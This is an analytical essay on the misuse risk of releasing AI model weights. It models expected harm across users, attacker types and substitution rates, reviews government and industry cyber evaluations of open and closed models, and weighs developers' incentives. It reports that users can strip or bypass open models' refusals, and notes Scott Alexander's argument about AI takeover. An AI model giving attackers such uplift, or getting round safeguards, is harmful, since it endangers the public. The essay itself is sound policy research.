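An epidemic spreads beyond the attacker's chosen victims. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. Their concern is a reason to work through the case, though it doesn't establish how likely such an attack is.

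Let each user bring benefit *b* and have a chance *p* of causing a disaster. The disaster wipes out everyone's benefits and costs a further *D*. The chance that none of the *n* users causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected value of the release is

$$bn(1-p)^n - D\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

The first term is the benefit if no user causes a disaster, multiplied by the chance that none does. The second is the harm from the disaster, multiplied by the chance that at least one user causes it. The figures below are illustrative and assume that *p* is one in 10,000 and *D* is 1,000 times *b*.

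| Users | Chance of a disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about +810b |
| 10,000 | 63% | about +3,050b |
| 36,000 | 97% | close to zero |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% | about −995b |

The value peaks at about 9,000 users and turns negative near 36,000. Each new user adds the same benefit and the same small risk, but that risk threatens everything earlier users have gained. The potential loss therefore grows from a small one at 1,000 users to a large one at 30,000.

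Expected value is also a lenient standard. At 10,000 users, a disaster is more likely than not, yet the release's expected value is close to its maximum because a 37 per cent chance of keeping 10,000b outweighs the risk of disaster. Few governments would accept those odds when the disaster could be a pandemic, so a cautious one would limit access to far fewer than 36,000 users.

The curve has the same shape when the numbers are larger. If *p* is one in 100 million and *D* is 10 million times *b*, the sign changes near 360 million users.

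Releasing some capabilities is bad even if only one person gets access. This happens when *pD*, the expected harm of disaster from the first user, exceeds *b*. In the table *pD* is 0.1b, but if *D* were 20,000b, *pD* would be 2b. The first user would then bring an expected net loss of about 1b, and every further user would add to it.

A small trial can also give false reassurance about a wider release. With the table's figures, a trial with 1,000 users would end without a disaster about nine times in ten, although releasing the same AI model to 100,000 people would almost certainly end in one.

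### A harmful few and a well-meaning majority

The benefits of limited access to dangerous knowledge don't prove that wide access is safe. In the table, the result is good when 10,000 people have access but bad when 100,000 do. A common defence of open weights overlooks this difference. It argues that a model that teaches virology does nothing new, because textbooks and teachers already spread the same knowledge and society benefits when people study it.

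Universities also filter their students to some extent. Learning virology there takes years of effort among colleagues who may notice if someone seems dangerous, while a person with a model can learn alone. If the filter works, *p* rises as access widens. Suppose the first 10,000 users each have the original chance of one in 10,000 of causing a disaster, and the next 10,000 each have a chance of three in 10,000. The expected value at 20,000 users is then about −620b, compared with +1,840b if everyone had the original chance. But educated people can also intend harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, recruited from leading universities.

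Supporters of open release reply that well-meaning users vastly outnumber harmful ones, with perhaps thousands of people asking a model how to prevent a disaster for every person who asks how to cause one. Encyclopedias and public education also help criminals, but few people think the world would be better without either. On this view, if the worst attackers have the resources to get a model some other way, restriction mostly keeps the model from the majority who would have used it to work against them.

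The two sides disagree about whether the majority can contain a harmful user. The table is based on the assumption that it can't, so one success destroys everyone else's gains, and *p* stays the same however many people work on defence. If either condition fails, the result changes greatly. If the disaster still does 1,000b of harm but leaves other people's benefits intact, release to 100,000 users is worth about +99,000b. If increasing the number of users from 1,000 to 100,000 improves defence enough to cut each user's chance of causing a disaster by a factor of a hundred, the overall chance stays just under 10 per cent and the release is worth about +90,000b.

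The argument that many well-meaning users can offset a few attackers is stronger for most software than for biology. A criminal who breaks into one company leaves the others running, and a repair to shared software protects all of them. A program that spreads by itself, however, could do far more damage. Thousands of people may work on a vaccine for a contagious virus and still finish too late.

### Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers

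The single *p* in the formula averages over very different people. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state or an organised criminal group, can find a substitute if a developer withholds its model. The opportunistic attackers described earlier usually can't, so they gain nearly all of the capability a release offers. Open release therefore adds few sophisticated adversaries but may add many opportunistic attackers, which is why *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the two groups separately.

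Whether many opportunists or a few skilled attackers matter more depends on the harm. A thousand opportunists may do a lot of damage with extortion and stolen passwords even if each is fairly incompetent. A single success is enough to cause an epidemic, but it takes laboratory work that most opportunists could not do. The most worrying release would supply the one missing piece to a small group that already has the skill and the intention.

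In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A biologist with no money, for example, needs different help from a rich group that knows no biology. Zhang wants developers to state which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, because a test designed around a beginner is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

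Dividing attackers into sophisticated adversaries and opportunists may also overstate how self-sufficient the sophisticated ones are. Zhang reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If a closed model can help such a programme, a comparable open one might help both the programme and the opportunists.

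### Price

The number of downloads is a poor guide to *n*, the number of people who can use the dangerous capability. Whether someone can use it depends on its price, the hardware it needs, their skill and any remaining safeguards.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published some of the most useful price estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

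AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks. The table pairs each closed model with the open model AISI compared it to. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run | Cost per shorter task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | roughly $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | roughly $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | roughly $85 | $12.50 |
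| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These cost estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the same number of tokens might achieve less against a well-run company.

The figures give the price of an attempt, which can be very different from the price of a success. For the cost of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. Some of those attempts may succeed if the model fails by bad luck, but they will all fail at the same point if it lacks a necessary skill. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been a leader in cyber abilities. AISI could not tell from the runs whether models stalled because they lacked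 hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

For a single attack, the price difference probably adds few attackers, because someone willing to break into a company can usually find $85. The difference matters much more to someone who wants to attack many networks and see which ones they can break into. At these prices, a thousand runs cost about $85,000 with Opus, $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lone opportunist could afford the DeepSeek runs, while the Opus runs would suit an established gang. Defenders save just as much when they check a thousand networks, but they benefit only if they have the staff to act on what they find.

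These prices are for hosted use, so an attacker who wants to stay out of a provider's logs needs their own hardware or a host that doesn't monitor its users.

### Hardware

The largest open models are still hard to run at a useful speed. The recommended configuration for Kimi K3 has at least 64 specialised chips, and few opportunists have anything close to that. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore counts a user as having effective access to such a model only once they have both the weights and the means to run them, which may be long after the weights are published.

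This barrier is lower than the number of chips suggests. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technology company's blog post, describes colibri, a program that runs GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer can have. GLM-5.2 is partly made up of many specialised components, called experts, and needs only some of them at a time. Colibri keeps the parts that are always in use in memory and reads the experts from the disk as they are needed. Reading from a disk is slow, so the user gives up speed to use cheaper hardware.

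How much slow hardware limits misuse depends on the task. Suppose, for illustration, that a home computer handles one token a second. An answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes, which is tolerable for someone with a single question. A 100-million-token attack takes more than three years, by which time the target will probably have fixed its flaws. Slow hardware therefore does more to stop long automated attacks than to stop people getting advice. This is a concern in biology, where a few good answers might be what an attacker lacks.

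Renting chips weakens the hardware barrier further, because an attacker needs them only for the length of an attack. Rental companies may ask for identification and payment details, which deters some people and gives investigators leads. Hardware limits *n* best when these companies know who their customers are.

### Skill

A model that can do part of an attack is most useful to someone who can do the rest. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. It often surveyed the target and made some progress in breaking in, but failed to build on it. In open-ended research into new flaws, it examined the software and wrote its own tools but finished nothing. An expert could continue from where the model stopped, but a beginner may not recognise that it has found something useful.

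Newer models leave less for the user to do. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

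Those conditions still keep some people out. The attacker has to choose a target and get initial access by stealing or buying a password. Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the leading American models at building exploits. On 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20. The government institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for those tests, so the public would not have had the same results from the hosted versions.

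By August, attackers needed even less skill. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed every time. That rate can be enough for an automated attacker, which can keep trying after many failures. The number of people who can misuse open models may therefore rise in jumps as each new model automates another step that used to need an expert, even if no more people download it.

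In biology, tests measure knowledge better than laboratory skill. Zhang describes OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the best models scored within five points of estimated human expert performance. An attacker with such a model would have less trouble finding out why an experiment had failed, but would still have to carry out the experiment.

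### Safeguards

The safety non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that its cyber and biology abilities were just a few months behind those of two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, so it did little to deter opportunists.

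SaferAI's estimate of GLM-5.2's ability is on the high side. Irregular placed the model closer to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found it less reliable than they are. Different tasks may explain the disagreement, since a model can do well on short questions and badly on a long attack. The finding on refusals has more support. AISI said that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

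Closed models refuse many more requests than open models, mostly because of software around the model. *CyberDualEval* (2026) scored models on how much they help with legitimate security work and with threatening work. Of 5,614 refusals by closed models, 5,586 came from the provider's filters or from switching the user to another model. A downloaded copy has neither safeguard, so publishing a closed model's weights would remove almost all of this protection even if nobody altered the model.

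The same filters reduce the number of defenders who get help. In *CyberDualEval*, the three open-weight models scored highest on both measures, with 62 to 68 per cent for safe usefulness and 59 to 64 per cent for threat. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely of the models to comply when it should have, though its high capability when it did comply partly offset this. An open release thus tends to increase the numbers of both helpful and harmful users, so the result again depends on how benefit grows with the first number and harm with the second.

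Before release, developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests or filter dangerous material out of its training data. CAISI warns that users who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards. A sophisticated adversary will do so, but some opportunists may give up at the first refusal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore weighs the share of casual misuse that default safeguards prevent against the share of defensive work they obstruct.

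Suppose a release without safeguards would cause 5 units of harm through opportunistic misuse and prevent 12 units through defence. If refusals stop 40 per cent of the misuse and 10 per cent of the defensive work, they prevent 2 units of harm but allow 1.2, so they are worth having. But if people can easily find altered copies without refusals, the refusals might stop only 10 per cent of the misuse, which would prevent 0.5 units of harm. If honest defenders kept using the original version, the refusals would still allow 1.2 units, and would therefore do more harm than good.

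## Why it matters who releases and who already has the capability

How much attackers gain from a release depends on what they can already use. The same weights therefore give attackers more when the leading developer releases them than when a follower does.

On a hypothetical test of some dangerous skill, the best closed model scores 100 and the best open-weight model scores 70. An attacker who can use only open models would gain 30 points if the closed model's developer published its weights. A developer that published a model scoring 80 would give him 10 points, and one that published a model scoring 65 would give him nothing, except perhaps a lower price. A foreign intelligence service that had already stolen the closed model's weights would gain nothing from any of these releases.

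A developer can lead in open-weight models while trailing far behind the best closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when Z.ai released it, though still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 adds little for a company that already pays for one of those closed models, but a lot for a criminal whose requests they refuse. The marginal risk of the release therefore depends on whose alternatives it is measured against.

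### Waiting for a substitute

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds a welfare model around these differences. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model that helps with both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how to release it. Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders. The defenders are many separate maintainers and organisations. If the laboratory withholds the AI model, the adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't find one, so Commey treats their misuse as a yearly harm that increases when public access is cheap.

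Nobody knows in advance when a substitute will turn up, so the waiting times are random. Commey uses the exponential distribution, under which a group that is still waiting always has the same chance of success in the next month, however long it has waited. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having one after *t* years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

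His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

Adversaries may be faster because they have more routes, and the rates of independent routes add up. For example, their 0.95 might be 0.50 from rivals' open releases, 0.25 from using disguised accounts to train a copy on a hosted model's answers, and 0.20 from theft. Defenders who obey the law might have the same 0.50 from open releases and 0.20 from licensed access. A laboratory that made theft impossible would then cut the adversaries' rate to 0.75 without delaying defenders.

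When adversaries are faster, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders. Commey measures it with discounted time, which counts early years more than later ones. Over the whole future, a group with rate λ has the capability for this share of discounted time:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho}$$

With a discount rate ρ of 35 per cent a year, withholding leaves adversaries with the capability for 73 per cent of discounted time and defenders for 67 per cent. In the basic model, an open release gives both groups 100 per cent from the first day. Withholding favours adversaries on average whenever they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do, but at the baseline rates defenders still find one first about 42 per cent of the time.

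That last figure assumes that the two groups search independently, but in practice a rival's open release reaches both on the same day. With the illustrative routes above, both groups would get a substitute at the same time in 43 per cent of cases, adversaries would get one first in 39 per cent, and defenders would get one first in 17 per cent. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out such shared events.

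### Who gains within a year

A release adds nothing for people who would have found a substitute anyway. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the expected gain for each group after *t* years is the chance that it would still have been waiting, which is e^(−λt). After one year, Commey's baseline rates give these results:

| Group | Chance of a substitute without the release | Expected gain from the release |
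|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0 | nearly 1 |

Defenders gain about 28 per cent more from open release than sophisticated adversaries do, which is the best argument that restriction delays the wrong people. But opportunistic attackers gain about twice as much as defenders, because withholding had kept the capability from almost all of them.

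A unit of capability does different amounts of harm or good in different hands, so the table doesn't settle whether the release is good. If a unit prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands, defenders come out ahead by 0.11 before counting opportunistic attackers. The release then makes things worse if the opportunists, as a group, do more than about 11 per cent as much harm with a unit as the adversaries do. If cooperation among many defenders doubles the value of each unit they gain, that threshold rises to 61 per cent. Both calculations leave out the model's ordinary benefits and the lasting losses from being unable to recall it.

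A model's usefulness can also differ between attack and defence. If it is more than 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defence, sophisticated adversaries gain more than defenders, even though the adversaries find substitutes faster. In biology, the ratio could easily be higher than 1.28.

Adversaries can also be slower than defenders to find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so the release adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. This could happen if a developer guarded its weights well and gave vetted defenders access quickly. Withholding the weights would then delay adversaries, as intended.

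### When release beats control

People often defend a release by saying that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway. Commey's model shows how much this argument can prove.

If adversaries would never find a substitute, control beats release by a present value of *K*, after counting ordinary benefits, defence, opportunistic misuse and lasting losses. If they instead find substitutes at rate λ and everything else stays the same, including the defenders' rate, control prevents less harm and its advantage falls below *K*.

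In the notation used earlier, adversaries who have the capability do αx units of harm a year, which has a present value of αx/ρ. Under control they still do the share λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm. The value of release minus the value of control is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha x}{\rho} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho} - K$$

This rises as λ rises. Setting it to zero gives the rate at which the two policies are equally good:

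$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho K}{\alpha x}$$

Here θ is control's initial lead as a share of all the harm adversaries could do. Release is better if adversaries find substitutes faster than the rate λ*, and control is better if they are slower.

For example, if αx is 1 and ρ is 0.35, the adversaries' harm has a present value of 2.86. If *K* is 2, then θ is 0.7 and λ* is about 0.82 a year, an average wait of 15 months. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, release is slightly better than control, but control would be better if improved security cut the adversaries' rate to 0.5.

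The threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If *K* were 3, control would be better even if adversaries already had a perfect substitute, because opportunistic misuse and lasting losses alone would outweigh the benefits of release. If *K* were negative, release would be better even if adversaries could never find a substitute. How quickly adversaries find substitutes can determine whether release or control is better only between these extremes, so someone who says that the Chinese or Russian government will soon have the capability has not yet given a sufficient reason to publish it.

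### A comparison of four policies

Commey also compares four policies numerically: controlled access; a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the AI model before the public; open weights with safeguards; and open weights with minimal restrictions. The comparison uses a version of his mathematical model in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He varied thirteen inputs, including substitution rates, opportunistic misuse and the losses from being unable to recall a release. He tested 2,048 combinations, spread evenly over ranges he had chosen, and recorded the best policy for each, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

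| Policy | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the narrow ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of cases, so its share more than quadrupled as the ranges widened. Someone could make control look good or bad just by choosing the ranges. The 43.6 per cent is therefore not the probability that publishing with safeguards is right. Commey warns that the inputs are illustrative and that the shares have no meaning as probabilities.

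The comparison is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 per cent when it was in the highest. That share varied much less with adversaries' substitution speed, falling from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. It fell further, from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent, as the ordinary benefits of wider access grew. In this model, the number of casual attackers a release would equip and the good ordinary users would get from it matter at least as much as whether China or organised criminals will catch up, which is often the focus of public argument.

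Researchers have measured few of these inputs. Commey's unknowns include how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how long adversaries and defenders would each need to get an adequate substitute. He also kept the discount rate at 35 per cent in every case. At 5 per cent, the baseline adversaries and defenders would have the capability for 95 and 93 per cent of discounted time, respectively, even if it were controlled, so delay would matter very little and permanent effects would dominate.

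His practical conclusion is more secure than any of the percentages. A rule based only on a model's capability is incomplete, because two equally capable models can call for different release decisions if people have different substitutes for them.

### How far open models lag

The closest evidence on waiting times is the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model that matches it. Researchers who measured this lag in 2026 got different results.

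AISI reported in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cyber tests. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave the shortest estimate, putting the best open model about three months behind on 3 December.

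| Source | Models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A general index covers many skills, and a model can catch up on most of them while remaining further behind at breaking into computers. The cyber figures are more relevant to dangerous capabilities, but we can't infer anything about biology from them.

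The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. A model's lag is smallest on release day, and people who depend on open models usually face a longer one. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the leaders' real advantage may be greater.

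Open models tend to trail closed ones by more on harder tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but matched only a model nearly seven months older on a long simulated attack. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The testing company Vals found a similar pattern, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to pass from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's completed 27.

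Easy tests can hide a gap completely. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had suspected that leading models were already close to the highest score CyberGym allows, in which case the test can't show which model is better.

Another weakness of public tests is that developers can train for them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where, according to the analysis, the models may perform worse.

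A follower can also stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability, because some months bring more progress than others. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but added that "the months are denser now". Tests from December support him. AISI built a well-protected simulated company network, and two of OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people defended the network, and a faulty router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, switching from the older model to the newer ones would have taken an attacker from no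 success on this task to a reliable method costing a few hundred dollars.

### From a lag to an attacker's wait

None of these lags can serve as λ in Commey's model, because λ describes how soon a particular group can use an adequate substitute, not the time between two release dates.

Some attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up with the frontier. They may steal a closed model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or get round a hosted model's safeguards. They may also not need the best model. GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier, but in October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI reported that it had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did this for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

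Other attackers wait longer because they have to find hardware and learn to use the model. In an August 2025 study listed on the same page, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For someone who wants to run everything at home, that is a better guide than Raschka's three months. A hospital without technical staff may likewise wait longer than a criminal group, even though both can download the same file on the same day.

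The lag does help to show what a leader's decision changes. Suppose an attacker can get the capability only through a rival's open release in six months. If the leader publishes today, the attacker gets it six months early, but after that he is no better off than he would have been anyway. Whether early access does much damage depends on what defenders would have repaired in those six months. AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders with closed models can prepare. Such preparation helps much more in software than in biology.

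The calculation also assumes that the rival will release its model, an assumption Shevlane and Dafoe would not allow a developer to make. But such releases do happen. Commey gives the example of DeepSeek, which in January 2025 published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained from it. After that, no single American laboratory could keep such abilities scarce by withholding its own model.

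### Did Claude Mythos's abilities spread within weeks?

The best-known dispute about substitutes concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that this restricted one model but did not contain its abilities. Its *Model Panic* reports that within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had obtained comparable results on the same programs, using older open-weight models. Aisle ran many models in parallel and compared them to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that Fugu, which coordinates several models, matched Mythos. Uren came to a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

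Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, distinguishes between finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. R Street's account mostly passes over this distinction.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's testers at AISI also reported that the model did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated multi-step attacks. It completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

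The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos was better at judging how serious a flaw was and raised fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of work.

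R Street's claim is therefore plausible for finding flaws, where Mythos may never have had much of a lead, but weak for writing exploits. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, GLM-5.2, released in June, never gained full control of a program. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one set of browser flaws, so an open-weight substitute for that skill took about four months. That is short, but several times longer than "within weeks", and Anthropic's partners were finding thousands of flaws during that time.

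A closed substitute may have arrived sooner. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at both skills. Epoch AI was sceptical of similar comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5, because some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one defenders received, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Whichever model is better, GPT-5.5-Cyber gives approved defenders a second supplier but does little for opportunistic attackers, because it is closed and OpenAI restricts access to it.

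The security companies Vidoc and Aisle built systems to make older models work together. A well-organised criminal group might do the same, but a beginner would find it much harder. Mythos seems to require less skill from its user. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that earlier models had needed detailed instructions, while Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt.

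R Street asks whether restricting a model controls the capability itself or only who can use it easily, and regards the second as a failure. That is probably right for sophisticated adversaries, but opportunistic attackers depend almost entirely on ease of use, and Commey's comparison suggests that these attackers strongly affect whether control is worthwhile.

### If closed models stay ahead

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written for Astral Codex Ten the month after the July letter, Scott Alexander makes a different argument for worrying less about followers. He is neutral on open weights and expects them to prove unsustainable, but he opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He estimates that the closed frontier has stayed about six months ahead for several years.

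Alexander applies this first to the danger that AI systems might take control from people. If the leading closed systems are safe but a later open one is not, the closed systems' developers have about six months to notice the danger, warn others and prepare, using their stronger systems to help. He adds that people who download a model can use it but can't easily improve it, because training takes so much computing power. He objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to publish its work because he then thought that anyone with the published methods could become a leading developer.

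Alexander finds misuse by people "more troubling", but thinks governments will react in time. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments to restrict the models long before the internet collapses. He expects the same in biology, where most attackers have been incompetent. He thinks AI will double the harm of an attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold, and that even a small AI-assisted attack would cause a political panic. The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI would only double its harm, so the first AI-assisted attack could be a catastrophe.

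The argument holds only if the developer that publishes is behind the leader. If the leader published a model with a new dangerous ability, nobody would have had six months to study it first. The lead must also be long enough for the remedy, and according to AISI's figures, it has been shrinking for cyber tasks. Alexander grants that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so it is a large assumption that the leading closed systems will be trustworthy.

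Waiting for a first disaster has another drawback with open weights, because a government can stop the next release but can't recall the model that caused the disaster. Alexander's approach therefore makes most sense where a first disaster would be small and defenders could quickly fix the weakness it exposed, as with much computer crime.

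## What developers and states gain by releasing or withholding

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights compares its own gains with the harm it will bear itself. The public interest includes everyone's gains and all of the harm, so a sensible choice for the developer can be bad for the public. A government that counts only the effects on its own residents has the same problem.

### The share of the harm that a releaser bears

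Let *g* be what an actor gains by releasing a model rather than withholding it, such as customers, investment and prestige, minus the fees it gives up. Let *H* be the total harm the release adds, and *s* the share of that harm the actor bears. The actor releases the model when

$$g > sH$$

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* models the same idea with a private laboratory that maximises its profit minus a fraction of the expected harm. A company bears harm when victims sue it, customers leave it or attackers use the model against it. A state bears the harm to its own people and businesses.

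If releasing a model would cause total harm *H*, an actor that bears 20 per cent of the harm releases it if it gains more than 0.2*H*, while a group that bears 70 per cent needs a gain of more than 0.7*H*. With a gain of 0.4*H*, the single actor would release the model and the group would not.

The group's gain will usually differ too. Suppose *H* is 100 units and a country that bears 20 of them would gain 40 from a release, including 25 in business its companies take from companies in other countries. If those countries join it in a group that bears 70 units of the harm, the 25 units cancel out, which leaves a gain of 15. But the group also counts what its other members' hospitals and small companies get from the model. If that is worth 60 units, the total gain is 75 and the group should release the model. A larger group counts more of the harm and more of the benefit, so its decision comes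 closer to the one that is best for everyone, but that decision isn't always more restrictive.

### Too much restriction and too much release

A developer that depends on access fees may withhold a model whose release would benefit the public, while one that profits from wide adoption may publish a model that does more harm than good. In this illustration, both developers bear 20 per cent of the harm.

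| | Developer that sells access | Developer that wants wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gain from release | −30 | +25 |
| Benefit to everyone else | 90 | 45 |
| Total harm | 20 | 100 |
| Harm it bears | 4 | 20 |
| What it does | Withholds | Releases |
| Net effect of release on everyone | +40 | −30 |

The company selling access loses 30 units in fees. Much of that is money its customers would keep, which is part of the 90, so, for the public, the loss is partly a transfer.

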